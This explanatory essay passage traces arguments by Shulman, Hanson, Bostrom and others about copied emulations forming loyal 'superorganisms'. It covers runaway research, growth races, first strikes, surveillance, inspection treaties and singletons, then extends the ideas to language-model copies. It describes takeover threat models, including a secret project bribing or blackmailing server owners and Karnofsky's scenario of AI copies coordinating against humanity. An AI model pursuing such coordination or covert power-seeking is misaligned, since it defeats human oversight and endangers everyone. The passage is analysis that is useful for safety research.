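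Sotala and Valpola don't settle whether an operator could transfer memories and skills without also transferring values, which is the most important question for Shulman's purposes. If this is possible, the clan could add the shipping lawyer's expertise to a saved state whose loyalty it has already tested. Otherwise, it would also copy her distrust of shipping companies, and merging would bring back the drift that replacement was meant to remove. Merging can also reveal disagreements. In one of Sotala and Valpola's examples, two minds join to promote communism, study it more closely, and discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. An enemy might even damage a group by building a flawed mind and sending it to join.

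Minds with different aims might merge instead of making a treaty. Sotala and Valpola imagine one mind that wants to protect Finland's economic interests and another that wants to protect Sweden's. Once merged, they pursue both aims, and neither can betray the other. Merging would therefore bind them as a contract does, without needing a court to enforce it, provided that the merged mind never splits. But it would also create new problems for courts. If a copy of Ruth who has agreed to stop at noon merges at 11.50 with another who has a ten-year contract, a judge would have to decide whether the merged mind must stop at noon.

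### How large a loyal group could grow

In a note added to his reply, Hanson conceded that copies of the same emulation will coordinate a bit better because they will naturally find it easier to agree on values. He expected such copies where emulations work like copied software, since it will be efficient to train one intensely and copy it to do a whole range of tasks. But he saw no reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales. Even if sharing more values than people do now were an advantage, he thought, it would make groups somewhat larger but would not unite the world.

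His concession could cover some very large groups. A clan of ten million, as in the earlier example of a mass labour market, is several times larger than any firm's workforce today. If its members were all copied from one trained lawyer, they would fit Hanson's description of copies that coordinate better than ordinary workers. They would still need other clans for accounting, cooling and other work that lawyers do badly.

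Shulman's paper allows for many superorganisms, though Hanson read it as arguing that emulations would quickly lead to one or a few powerful ones. Shulman expected superorganisms "of one sort or another" to dominate the market, and he thought several with different values might agree to form a world government. His argument therefore works without one set of values spreading everywhere, as long as each group is large and united enough to keep its side of the agreement.

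Dai gave the best reply to the argument that size alone would make a united group clumsy. He borrowed Hanson's own suggestion that a company could run each division like a separate business while a chief executive looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating them. If everyone shared the same aims, the divisions could also charge each other efficient prices, so growth would bring some gains and few extra costs. Shah objected that the divisions would no longer face competition from other firms and would survive or fail together. Dai answered that each division could keep its own accounts and the company could close those that made losses, though he admitted that it might be hard to tell how much a loss-making division helped the others. Shah thought this was a good point, but he had been imagining divisions that each become the only supplier in their field. If Ruth's clan owned the only cooling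 company in a city, the company might make a profit every year without anyone knowing that a rival could have done the work for half the price.

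## From more copies to an economic and military lead

A loyal group no larger than a big firm could still upset the balance of power between countries if it worked on the right problem. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, posted on 22 November 2008, Shulman argued that this problem was emulation itself. Once a project can run an emulated engineer for less than a human engineer's salary, it can copy the emulation instead of recruiting, and have the copies work on making emulations cheaper. Each improvement lets the project run more copies on the same machines. Hardware, rather than a shortage of experts, then limits its progress.

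### Research by copies

Shulman's model has three quantities. The stock of knowledge, *s*, is the number of standardised researcher-years that people or emulations have spent on improving the design. The hardware base, *h*, is the amount of computing hardware the project has. Efficiency, *e*, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it depends on *s*. Knowledge therefore grows at the rate

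d*s*/d*t* = *h* · *e*(*s*)

He described the consequences only in words, and a reader asked for someone to explain them with equations. The simplest case is *e* = *ks*, where *k* is a constant, so that efficiency rises in proportion to knowledge. If *s*₀ is the knowledge at the start and *h* stays fixed, the solution is

*s* = *s*₀ exp(*hkt*)

and knowledge doubles every 0.69/(*hk*) years. Suppose that a project begins with 10,000 researcher-years of knowledge and enough hardware for 10,000 emulated researchers. Then *hk* is 1, and knowledge doubles every 36 weeks.

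If efficiency rises only with the square root of knowledge, each doubling of knowledge takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. If it rises with the square of knowledge, each doubling takes half as long: six months, then three, then six weeks. The equation then gives infinite knowledge after a year. Efficiency must have some physical limit, so no real project would get that far, but a project on this path would reach its limit very suddenly.

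The table compares the same project after one year with its original hardware and with ten times as much.

| Efficiency rises with | Knowledge after a year | With ten times the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| square root of knowledge | 2.25 times the start | 36 times the start |
| knowledge | 2.7 times the start | 22,000 times the start |
| square of knowledge | runs away at 12 months | runs away at 5 weeks |

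Shulman wrote that steady doubling would need *e* to be "a very specific function" of *s*, and a different function for each value of *h*. The function has to differ only if the doubling time must be the same for every *h*. When efficiency is proportional to knowledge, growth is steady with any amount of hardware, and more hardware shortens the doubling time.

He was right that exact proportionality is a special case. In *Observing Optimization*, Yudkowsky likewise asked whether real curves fall into "the narrow range that would permit a smooth soft takeoff". But growth can be close to steady without exact proportionality. If efficiency rises with knowledge to the power of 1.1, each doubling of knowledge takes 7% less time than the last. After ten doublings, the project knows a thousand times as much as at the start, but the doubling time has only halved.

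Shulman also claimed that much less hardware would make self-improvement extremely slow, while ten times more would cause an immediate explosion. But in his own equation, ten times the hardware only makes the same events happen ten times sooner, and can't turn diminishing returns into accelerating ones. The timing still matters a great deal, because rivals and governments don't speed up along with the project.

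The lead of about a year that Hanson allowed could be modest or overwhelming, depending on how many machines the leader can get. Suppose that the best possible design is 1,000 times as efficient as the first one, and that efficiency is proportional to knowledge up to that limit. With its original hardware, the leader needs almost seven years to reach the limit, and after one year it is only 2.7 times as efficient as a rival who is just starting. With ten times the hardware, it reaches the limit in eight months, before the rival starts.

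The lead also depends on how much improvement is left by the time copies can take over the research. Hanson expected the easy cost reductions to run out after several orders of magnitude. Shulman replied that a few thousand human researchers would still be making substantial progress when emulations became cheap enough to replace them, since their progress would have brought the cost down that far. Suppose the easy improvements can cut costs a thousandfold. If the first working emulation costs a thousand times an engineer's salary, these improvements run out just as copies become affordable. If it costs only ten times a salary, the copies can still find a further hundredfold reduction.

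The equation overstates what large workforces can do. It counts a million researchers working for a day as equal to about 2,700 working for a year, although many research problems have steps that can't start until the previous one is finished. Shulman proposed using speed to address this, since an emulation can study a subject on fast hardware before the project copies it. But the project also has to test each redesigned emulation for signs of insanity, which takes up hardware too. If every researcher needs three test subjects, only a quarter of the hardware is doing research, and the research takes four times as long.

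### Getting the machines

A government could give the project much of the country's server capacity. Shulman thought this would let many millions of copies run at human speed immediately, because each would cost less than a well-paid human. If a copy costs $90,000 a year to run, a million copies would need machines that rent for $90 billion a year. The claim is plausible only if the country already has hardware on that scale or if emulations are far cheaper than the engineers they replace.

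Shulman expected nationalisation, but he also described how a private project might operate. Fast emulations could write books, music and games, which the project would sell through an existing company's website without saying who made them. They could also staff phone sex lines, which would earn money while the software stayed in the building. The project might also anonymously approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who control server farms, prove its success by producing a complex original text immediately on request, and then persuade, bribe or blackmail them. Language models can now produce such texts, so this demonstration would no longer prove that the project had succeeded.

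In *Billion Dollar Bots*, posted the same day, James Miller gave a reason to doubt that a project could keep its success secret. He expected someone to build the first emulation at a loss, for the prestige. With $300 million, a group could rent about $3 billion worth of hardware at off-peak times for the thousand hours it needed. The emulation might run at a tenth of human speed and would be useless as a worker, but everyone would know years in advance that cheap emulations were coming.

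Miller thought governments would then spend trillions on rival projects. The American and Chinese militaries might both prefer to go slowly and make sure emulations were safe, but each would do better by taking risks, whatever the other did. Early warning would therefore make a secret lead less likely and an open race more likely.

Hanson objected that even with plenty of machines, the leader would have less of an advantage than Shulman supposed. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $50,000 a year to run and customers would pay $90,000 for her work. A project that keeps her for its own research gives up $90,000 of revenue, so she costs the project as much as she would cost anyone else. Yudkowsky replied that the project gets its researchers at wholesale prices and that this advantage compounds. Hanson answered that if buying from oneself saved so much, firms would merge into huge cooperatives,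 but real conglomerates are usually more efficient when broken up.

Shulman answered that nobody else would have these researchers. While the design stays secret, rivals have to pay human salaries for the same work, and selling emulations would risk revealing the design. Hanson is right about a project that rents emulations to anyone, since its rivals can hire them too. But a project that sells none can do research at a little over half its rivals' cost, and the gap widens with each improvement.

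Miller objected that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed, so the leader's income would be no advantage. Shulman replied that lenders would have to trust the courts to collect the debt, and that a successful project might be too powerful for any court to make it pay.

### Growth races between countries

Shulman's 2010 paper extends the argument from projects to whole economies. Regulation within one country might protect emulations from deletion, but another country could allow self-sacrificing copies and grow faster. If the permissive economy doubles every *a* weeks and the restrictive one every *b* weeks, then after *t* weeks the ratio of their sizes has risen by a factor of

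2^(*t*/*a* − *t*/*b*)

Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one doubles every four weeks and the other every five. In a year the first doubles 13 times and the second 10.4 times, so the first ends up about six times as large. With doubling times of 20 and 25 years, closer to those of economies today, the same lead would take 260 years.

Shulman wrote of "a major productivity or growth advantage", and the two have different effects. If short-lived copies double a country's output once without changing its growth rate, the country stays twice as rich as its neighbour. It pulls further ahead only if the extra output goes into faster growth. That is likely in an emulation economy, which grows mainly by building more machines to run more workers. If machines and workers take five weeks to build their own equivalent, 25% more output per machine could cut that time to four weeks. Twice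 the output per machine could cut it to two and a half, and after a year the country's economy would be more than a thousand times the size of a neighbour's that still doubled every five weeks.

Better workers may not speed up construction that much. Hanson estimates that an emulation economy would double every few weeks, based partly on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass. If physical processes take up half of a five-week doubling time however good the workers are, a 25% gain in output shortens only the other half, and the economy doubles every four and a half weeks. The lead after a year is then just over twofold instead of sixfold.

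Even a small difference in growth rates would put a restrictive government under pressure to act early. With doubling times of four and five weeks, the permissive country's economy is two and a half times as large after six months. If the restrictive country then repeals its rules, both economies double every four weeks, but the permissive country's stays two and a half times as large. A government that doubts whether its neighbour will keep similar rules therefore has a reason to drop its own first, even if both would prefer that nobody deleted copies.

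Shulman expected restrictive countries either to give up their rules or to fall under the influence of a country that had none, perhaps by conquest. The pressure is weaker on a large country facing a small one. A country with six times its neighbour's output has a year before the neighbour draws level, although Hanson expects the whole emulation era to last only a year or two. Citizens of the restrictive country could also buy shares in the permissive one and get richer as it grew, but their government would still have the smaller economy to tax and the smaller army.

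In 2008, Hanson expected information leaks between competitors to limit any lead, though he allowed that the leading country might dominate the world as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. Leaks spread technical secrets, but they don't help a country that grows more slowly because it bans deleting copies. That country could know exactly how its neighbour grows faster and still be unwilling to do the same.

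### Striking first

A large enough lead might let one country disarm the others. Shulman added that a society of superorganisms would be more willing to accept enormous casualties. In his example, two powers each have weapons of mass destruction, and either can completely destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would destroy 90% of the attacker's inhabitants.

Self-concerned emulations have good reason not to attack, because each would face a 90% chance of death. If an emulation values her present life at 1 and her life after victory at *V*, attacking is worthwhile for her only if 0.1*V* > 1, meaning that victory would have to make her life more than ten times as good. Few wars would improve her life that much, particularly if she already has most of what she wants.

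A superorganism judges a war differently, because its members routinely accept deletion and care about how far the war advances the group's aims. With a tenth of its population left, the group needs about 3.3 doublings to return to its former size, which takes a little over 13 weeks at four weeks per doubling. If the two powers would otherwise have divided the world's land, energy and minerals equally, a patient group might well accept losing about three months of growth to double its share.

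The calculation depends on how quickly the survivors can rebuild. Shulman wrote that they would replace the dead on new hardware "using the spoils of war", but a strike that completely destroys the enemy may leave few spoils. The enemy's emulations run on its machines, so a bomb that kills them also wrecks the machines. An attack through computer networks might erase the emulations and leave the hardware intact, and the attacker could then run its own copies on it at once. If the enemy retaliated in the same way, the attacker would also keep its own machines and might restart its dead from saved states within hours.

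Bombs could do more damage to industry than to the population. Hanson expects most emulations to live in a few dense cities, so a handful of warheads could destroy most of a country's hardware and the factories that make it. If only 1% of the factories survived, recovery would take 6.6 doublings, or nearly 27 weeks. This assumes the surviving factories can supply one another. If the attacker loses every plant that makes one essential component, and building a replacement plant takes a year, its industry stops growing for that year.

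A third country would change the result even if rebuilding went smoothly. Suppose it was as large as the attacker before the war. After the war it is ten times as large as the attacker. The attacker regains its former size over 13 weeks, but the third country also grows tenfold in that time, so it is still ten times as large. Shulman's example is therefore much more persuasive for a world with two powers than for one with three.

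A superorganism that is indifferent to casualties can still be deterred. If its members care about a shared project, an enemy can threaten the project by targeting the group's chip factories and the archives that hold its saved states. Even a small chance of losing every saved state might deter a group that would willingly sacrifice 90% of its running copies. But the group could hide archives in many places, and the enemy would have to find nearly all of them.

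Saved states also reduce the difference between the two societies. A self-concerned emulation might refuse to die for another copy but be content to return from a snapshot taken five minutes before the bombs fell. The greater danger for her is that nobody restarts her. With 90% of the machines gone, most of the population would have to wait in storage, and whoever was rebuilding the country might prefer to run more copies of its best engineers. An emulation without savings would depend on someone else to pay for her hardware, so she would have more reason to fear the war than a rich one.

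Shulman's contrast works best if the emulations who would bear the risk also make the decision. A ruler with a protected archive and money for a new machine could start a war that his self-concerned subjects would have refused. They might desert or sabotage the attack if they learned of it in time. Desertion and sabotage are less likely if his soldiers belong to a superorganism and share his aims.

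### How much emulations would change war

Hanson had concluded in 1994 that there were "no clear military implications" beyond the speed of the transition and the general risks of change. He recognised that soldiers with recent backups wouldn't need to fear death and that their commanders would lose only bodies and brains, not skill and experience. But he regarded this as cheaper labour applied to fighting, which wouldn't determine whether attack costs more than defence or how fast countries can arm compared with how fast they grow.

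This is a strong objection to Shulman's example, which assumes that attackers can destroy their enemies completely. Copying gives no reason to expect such weapons. The speed of rearmament also affects the growth race. Suppose a weapon takes six months to build. At the end of the year in which the permissive country becomes six times as rich, its newest weapons are the ones it ordered when it was two and a half times as rich. If both countries spent the same share of output on them, its lead in new weapons is also only two and a half to one.

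But cheaper labour can be a large military advantage when only one side has it, and Hanson doesn't consider a country that refuses to use the cheapest kind in his 1994 essay. He also says little about soldiers who would stay loyal even if they might lose everything. An ordinary soldier with a backup may fight bravely because she expects to come back. If the enemy threatens her backup too, she has a reason to go on only if she is committed to something beyond herself.

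In the 2008 debate, Hanson accused Shulman and Miller of assuming that everyone would expect total war and act accordingly. He pointed out that wars are rare and becoming rarer, and that nuclear weapons are useful only for war, whereas countries would adopt emulations, like most other technology, to lower their costs. Shulman said he did not think peace was impossible. He argued that states usually spare outsiders partly because they can trade with them or tax them, and that this reason disappears when the outsiders' labour is worth less than it costs to keep them alive. In an arms race with a decisive prize, states would then need either treaties with inspections or trust in the leader's motives.

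Shulman's point applies most directly to human workers, whose wages emulations could push below subsistence. It applies less well to a war between two emulation economies, which could still trade with each other. Their main reasons to attack would be land, energy and the fear that the other side will attack first. Miller, who thought war was rare today mostly because it doesn't pay, recalled that the mathematician John von Neumann had advocated a first strike on the Soviet Union. A very intelligent person can therefore favour such a plan, though a government can reject it, as the United States did.

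By 2016, Hanson saw reasons for both more and less war. In his summary of *The Age of Em*, poverty makes war more likely, while the greater age of most emulations makes it less likely. Big cities mean fewer small wars but more big ones. He adds that although emulations "need not fear death, they'd fear war's destruction". Few could afford to replace a destroyed machine. This fear would restrain clans whose members have jobs, teams and retirements to protect, but would restrain a superorganism only as far as the destruction set back its aims.

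In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) put more weight on computer security than on the emulations' attitudes to death. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can protect their processing time from thieves, but more likely to destabilise relations between countries if processing time is easy to steal. One reason may be that, by Shulman's equation, a project that secretly took control of ten times its own hardware would do ten months' research in one. Theft also gives the attacker working machines, which bombing would destroy, and the victim may not know whom to retaliate against.

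Eckersley and Sandberg also concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Hanson gave a similar warning in 1994: delay would let the supporting technologies mature, making the transition more sudden and more likely to cause military instability. On Shulman's model, these are arguments for starting the race while *h* is small. Both arguments are weaker if the first emulations are too expensive to use for research, because the hardware will then have improved by the time copies begin to matter.

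Eckersley and Sandberg thought that whether researchers should publish their designs depends on the same security question. They tentatively favoured open science and open-source software because they saw some reason to think that computers running emulations could be made secure. Publication would give every country the same knowledge, so the leader would lose its secret advantage in efficiency. The country with the most machines would still be ahead. If those machines turned out to be insecure, everyone who had read the designs would know what to run on any they stole.

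## Policing, treaties and world government staffed by copies

Governments that feared a growth race or a first strike could agree to limit weapons or experiments on copies. They would need to catch anyone who cheated, at home and abroad. In 2010, Shulman suggested that copying could also supply the officials to do this.

### One official, copied many times

An operator starts every soldier, civil servant and police officer from one saved state that has passed the loyalty tests, and regularly replaces these copies to prevent value drift. Shulman thought a government might run billions of them, perhaps one for every other resident, which would let it observe and regulate people in extraordinary detail.

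An observer has to think about as fast as the person she watches, so she costs about as much to run. If a country has 10 million emulated residents who cost $12,000 a year each, giving each an observer adds $120 billion a year and takes up half the country's machines. An economy that would otherwise double every five weeks would take about ten weeks to double. After a year, it would be about a thirty-seventh the size of a neighbour that started at the same size and had no observers, so only a government without serious rivals could sustain this.

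Random spot checks covering 1% of each resident's time are much cheaper, at $1.2 billion a year. Someone who needs 100 separate hours to build a banned weapon then has about a 63% chance of being seen by an observer.

Hanson expects police to use short-lived copies that study private information and report only violations of the law. A copy could read all of someone's letters, find nothing illegal, and end without telling anyone their contents. How well this protects privacy depends on the law, because if a government bans criticism of itself, the copy would report any criticism it found.

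Shulman thought a staff of copies could ban weapons of mass destruction, enforce rules on copying, uphold a liberal democratic constitution, or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Copies could serve any of these ends because they pursue the aims of the saved emulation they are made from. People founding a democracy might choose someone who would refuse any order to cancel an election, while a dictator would choose someone who obeyed him.

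*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that religions and political institutions have survived for centuries partly because people can copy scriptures and constitutions unchanged. Saving an emulated judge's state would preserve the interpreter too, so the same judge could interpret a constitution in the same way for 500 years. That would hinder a would-be tyrant, but it could also hinder reform. An American judge saved in 1800 might have kept defending slavery long after most citizens rejected it.

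### How tyrannies have ended

Shulman cited Caplan's *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, on the danger of permanent totalitarianism. Caplan writes that brutal governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but that they needed only a small fraction of that brutality to keep power and used most of it to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. A ruler who could copy someone already willing to serve would need less terror to staff his government, though he might need no less to change everyone else.

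The main totalitarian states did not last long. Caplan points out that Hitler's regime was defeated in war after less than thirteen years, and that the Soviet and Chinese governments became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died (chapter excerpts on Econlib, 2005). He argues that revolutions select for bloodthirsty true believers, so prospects are bleak until the founding generation dies (*The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, Econlib). He blames the Soviet collapse on "half-hearted Communists like Gorbachev" and says that Stalin, in Gorbachev's position, would have murdered a few million people and stayed in power (Econlib, 2010). That explanation is incomplete because the Soviet economy was also failing, and loyal officials would not have fixed it.

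Caplan thinks totalitarian states face a dilemma over succession. They last only if their future leaders believe in the system. But if a state has freer rivals, these leaders must learn from abroad to keep up, and what they see there demoralises them.

Copying could let a ruler use foreign science without keeping officials who have seen life abroad. A copy could study the science for a day, write down the technical results and end, and later officials would come from a saved copy with no such experience. The ruler could also restart from a saved copy of himself instead of choosing an heir, although he would then know less and less about the country he governed.

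80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* mentions a more extreme possibility. A regime that ruled simulated people might reset the whole simulation to a time before its leaders lost control, so the rebels would not remember that they had nearly won.

Foreign armies could still defeat a regime with perfectly loyal officials, unless it ruled the world. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the great political danger, and "anything that helps solve the problem of succession" the great technological one. On Econlib (2008), he gave a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He admitted this was partly guesswork, and 80,000 Hours considers truly perpetual totalitarianism much less likely. Neither estimate is specifically about a world with emulations.

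### Fast rulers and sealed conferences

Hanson also expects copying to make strong central rulers more feasible, partly because a ruler could run faster than her subjects. A president could run at a thousand times human speed for about $12 million a year. She could also put short-lived copies of herself in the posts that require the most trust, such as guarding the treasury. Rulers today depend on ministers for these posts, and those ministers may plot against them.

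His other reason is that rulers could reassure wary citizens by using a safe, the sealed computer that let Ruth consult Tom without revealing her secret. Suppose the president wants to arrest a popular general on secret evidence. A copy of her and a copy of one of her critics enter the safe, where the critic's copy sees the evidence and answers yes or no to whether the arrest is justified. If the answer is yes, the public learns that a critic would support the arrest if he knew what she knows, but doesn't learn who her spies are.

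The critic's copy can judge only what the president's copy shows him. She could bring forged documents, which he can't leave to check. She could also threaten him where nobody else can see, so citizens would have to trust whoever built the safe. Repeated use would reveal secrets, because twenty yes-or-no answers can identify one person among a million.

These devices make one government stronger, but Hanson thought worldwide limits on copying would need strong surveillance that would be hard to manage. He also doubted that shared values could unite groups on that scale. Shulman proposed a way for governments with different values to run the surveillance together.

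### Inspectors from both sides

Shulman imagines two countries that distrust each other, each with a government staffed by its own superorganism. Suppose copies of Ruth run one and copies of Tom run the other, and the two governments agree not to develop a certain weapon. Ruth's government wants to inspect Tom's laboratories, but Tom's government fears that her inspectors will steal its designs or find its missile sites.

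Each inspection team would include at least one Ruth and one Tom. Ruth's government would then have an inspector whose loyalties it has tested, so it wouldn't have to rely on reports from Tom's officials. That inspector also needs the right training, since a loyal lawyer might not recognise a weapons laboratory.

While Ruth is in Tom's country, her hosts could tamper with the machine she runs on. They might alter her memories or show her false pictures of an empty laboratory. Shulman would run the team inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering and lets them all examine the incoming sensory feeds together. Both governments can read the code, but that doesn't prove that the chip runs it faithfully or that the camera is in the right building. The governments could manufacture the machines jointly and take some apart at random to check them. A hidden change to the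 hardware would still defeat the other safeguards, because Ruth might not be able to tell a good simulation from reality.

Anyone might do the banned work, so the teams would observe and test every citizen of both countries. But they can test only the citizens they know about. Tom's government might run 10,000 unregistered engineers in a secret server farm, so the inspectors would also have to track chips, electricity and waste heat to find it.

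If Ruth discovers a violation, the Tom beside her might try to silence her. Shulman therefore proposes giving every team member an independent way to alert the outside world. Her hosts could cut the connection, so the governments could agree to treat a missing all-clear signal as an alarm. False alarms are harder to prevent. Ruth's government might choose an inspector willing to invent a violation as a pretext for war. Tom could dispute her account, but other countries might not know which of them to believe.

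Inspectors could also hide military secrets in their reports. To prevent this, Shulman would make all messages public and too short to contain codes. The limit would have to be very strict, because 43 bits are enough to identify any ten-metre square on Earth, so three 20-bit messages in a code agreed beforehand could reveal a missile site. Ruth could leak much less if she could only report "all clear" or "violation", since every report of a violation would start an investigation. The program should also send reports at fixed times, so that she couldn't use delays as a code.

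Ruth might still remember the missile site when she went home. To prevent this, the program regularly returns the inspectors to their saved states, which also limits value drift. But resetting them also erases clues. If a laboratory buys one suspicious component a month and the program resets the team every week, no version of Ruth sees more than one purchase. The inspectors could leave notes for their successors inside the program, but it would then contain secrets that spies want. Shulman makes an exception to secrecy when a country has broken the treaty, letting the others use what the inspectors know to punish it, so Tom's government would have even more to fear from a false alarm.

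Shulman thought many superorganisms could join such an arrangement and together form a world government. If 50 lineages each supplied an inspector to every team, a cheat would have to deceive or corrupt all 50. But each team would need 50 machines, and if each inspector raised a false alarm once in 1,000 inspections, the team would raise one in nearly 1 of every 20 inspections. After a genuine alarm, the other members would still have to stop the violator before it finished the weapon.

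### The case for a single authority

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls major matters such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would qualify, and a moral code that people everywhere enforced on one another might too. A singleton can contain people with very different goals, so Shulman's superorganisms could form one even if they disagreed about most things.

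*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) argues that people might need a singleton to keep what they value, and describes two ways that unchecked competition might destroy those things even as the economy grew. In the first, emulations might hire specialised modules to do arithmetic, use language and eventually make their personal decisions. These more efficient emulations would gradually displace those who preferred to do such things themselves, and the result might be a rich and complex society in which nobody was conscious. In the second, workers might stay conscious but lose love, humour, play and art because constant drudgery was more productive.

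Bostrom doubted that art and play would survive as ways of showing off, like a peacock's tail, because much display in nature serves sexual selection and emulations reproduce by copying. An auditor could also check an emulation's abilities more easily than an audience could infer them from a poem. He did not predict that either scenario would happen, but thought past progress gave little reason to rule them out.

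Hanson assumes that nobody can usefully reorganise an emulated brain, and the outsourcing scenario could not happen while that remained true. His workers also keep pleasures that make them productive, but competition would no longer preserve those pleasures if a better-designed worker could do without them.

Suppose hobbyists spend 10% of their output on things they enjoy for their own sake, while workaholics reinvest everything. If workaholics double their wealth every five weeks, hobbyists double theirs about every five and a half. If both groups start with equal wealth, the workaholics have twice as much after a year and over a thousand times as much after ten. A government could even out the growth rates by taxing workaholics 10% and spending the money on art for the hobbyists. But then its whole economy would grow at the hobbyists' rate, and a neighbour without the tax would pull ahead.

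That is why Bostrom thought only a singleton could control evolution. He thought a country acting alone might drop such a policy even before its rivals overtook it, because it could foresee that they would. He also did not think governments could simply prevent workaholics from arising. They could check every copy for errors, but emulations would still change as they learned, and some people today would already give up leisure to make more copies of themselves.

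### Two risks that pull in opposite directions

Shulman concluded that superorganisms would make a singleton easier to create, because their copies could staff a government and enforce treaties. This would increase the danger of a singleton with terrible values but reduce the danger of endless competition. He expected superorganisms to want an agreement if they could get one, because competition would otherwise push them all to adopt changes that might cause insanity or alter their values. If they later competed to settle space, they might spend nearly all their resources on travelling faster and leave little for lives worth living.

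Shulman did not estimate which effect was larger. Let *p* be the chance that a singleton forms, *b* the chance that it turns out terribly if it does, and *m* the chance that competition destroys what people value if it doesn't. The total risk is

*pb* + (1 − *p*)*m*

Making a singleton more likely reduces this risk only if *b* is less than *m*. Suppose that superorganisms raise *p* from 30% to 70%, and that *m* is 50%. If *b* is 20%, the total risk falls from 41% to 29%. If *b* is 60%, it rises from 53% to 57%.

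The value of *b* probably depends on how the singleton forms. A treaty among many superorganisms would have to satisfy all of them, whereas a conqueror could impose any values it liked. Bostrom also warned that nothing outside a bad singleton could correct it, and that with good enough surveillance it might last forever. The citizens of a badly governed country, by contrast, can emigrate or copy better institutions abroad, and other countries may overtake or invade it.

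A competitive world could still form a singleton later, but Shulman saw two dangers in waiting. Competition might meanwhile give emulations values that humans would find worthless, and colonists might spread too far through space for any authority to unite them. He suggested trying to make the earliest emulations benevolent through careful selection, testing and cultivation, so that any later singleton would keep more human values. Whoever chose the first people to scan would then have enormous influence, and this would probably be a government if Shulman was right about nationalisation.

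## The argument carried over to AI systems, and tests with copies of language models

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom applies much of this reasoning to AI systems built from scratch, and he also covers emulations. In a chapter on a world of many competing minds, he credits Shulman with the idea of superorganisms and compares their members to the cells of a body.

In an earlier chapter, Bostrom considers why an AI project might pull ahead of its rivals. A company run by humans gets less efficient as it grows, partly because its employees have their own aims and may leak its secrets. The parts of an AI system need not have separate aims, so the system might avoid much of this loss. It would also have no unhappy staff for a rival to hire or bribe. This argument closely resembles Shulman's case for superorganisms, except that the AI system is unified by design, while Shulman's organiser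 has to find a loyal person, test her and keep replacing her copies.

### Larger firms and larger populations

In June 2019, Dai extended the argument to whole economies. Large companies can spread fixed costs over more customers, but coordination costs among humans rise faster than the number of people involved, so companies eventually stop growing. Dai argued that if every worker were an AI that did what the chief executive wanted, almost all the costs of conflicting aims would disappear.

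Suppose a firm with *n* workers produces 100*n* of value and loses 0.01*n*² to poor coordination. It does best with 5,000 workers. If conflicting aims cause 99% of the loss, using AI workers with a common aim raises the best size to 500,000. If conflicting aims cause only half the loss, and the rest comes from workers not knowing what their colleagues know, the best size rises only to 10,000. Dai's conclusion therefore depends on how much of the coordination problem is disloyalty, which Hanson had questioned in his reply to Shulman.

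Dai saw no efficiency reason why copies of one AI shouldn't run everything. He thought some countries might foresee this, nationalise their productive resources and put them all under one AI, then outcompete countries that refused. The argument gives more reason to expect very large organisations than a single dominant country, because several countries with similar AI could do the same. Dai's post doesn't mention emulations, but he compared AI copies with superorganisms in the comments. One reader noticed that Bostrom had already made many of the same points.

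*AGIs as collectives* explains why even a system trained on its own would probably end up as a group. Its owners would want to run many copies to get more work done, and copies doing research would be more efficient if they shared what they learned. The essay compares such a group to humanity, because chimpanzees lost control of their future to millions of humans who learned from one another rather than to one exceptionally clever human.

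Holden Karnofsky estimated how many copies there might be in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He assumed that training the first AI with roughly human abilities would take 10³⁰ computing operations, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a total of

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

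or about 300 million years. Its owner could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and do research on running more copies with the same hardware, much as emulated researchers do in Shulman's model.

Karnofsky thanks Shulman for discussion and quotes him, but doesn't cite the papers on emulations. He took his figures from a report by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. He also covers loyalty less thoroughly than Shulman's paper does. He asks readers to suppose that the AIs coordinate against humanity, then argues that they could win. In a footnote, he suggests that they might open email accounts and write to one another, which would let copies communicate but wouldn't give them a reason to want the same thing.

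The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel returned to the subject of firms in a 2025 essay, which he adapted as an animated film, *What will automated firms look like?* He argued that people overlook the collective advantages of AIs, which their owners can copy and merge in ways impossible with human workers. In his best-known example, an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, runs as a great many copies that oversee work throughout the company. Hanson's ruler similarly puts short-lived copies of herself in the posts that require the most trust.

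A reader of Patel's essay objected that computing power would limit such firms. With a fixed computing budget, two agents (AI models that use tools and carry out tasks on their own) can each do only half as much computation as one. At best they finish in half the time, and they use some of the budget reporting their work to each other. On this view, a firm should run many copies when it is in a hurry or the work divides easily, and otherwise let one agent work for longer.

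### What is different about a trained model

An instance of a language model consists of the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and a context, which holds the instructions, messages and results the instance has received. The weights normally stay the same while the instance works. After a task, the operator can discard the context and start another instance from the same weights.

Shulman's resets are ordinary practice with language models. His organiser needed emulations who would consent to deletion, because a copy of Ruth, the emulated contract lawyer, would inherit a human attachment to staying alive. A language model has learned from people's writing about fearing death, but it doesn't have their evolutionary history. Companies end millions of conversations a day without asking the instances.

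Resetting still erases what an instance has learned, but developers, unlike Ruth's operator, can train the next version of a model on records from many instances. This avoids some of the difficulty of merging separately trained minds. Value drift also takes a different form. An instance that runs for an hour can't be changed by years of experience, but a long context or notes left by an earlier instance can alter its behaviour in that time.

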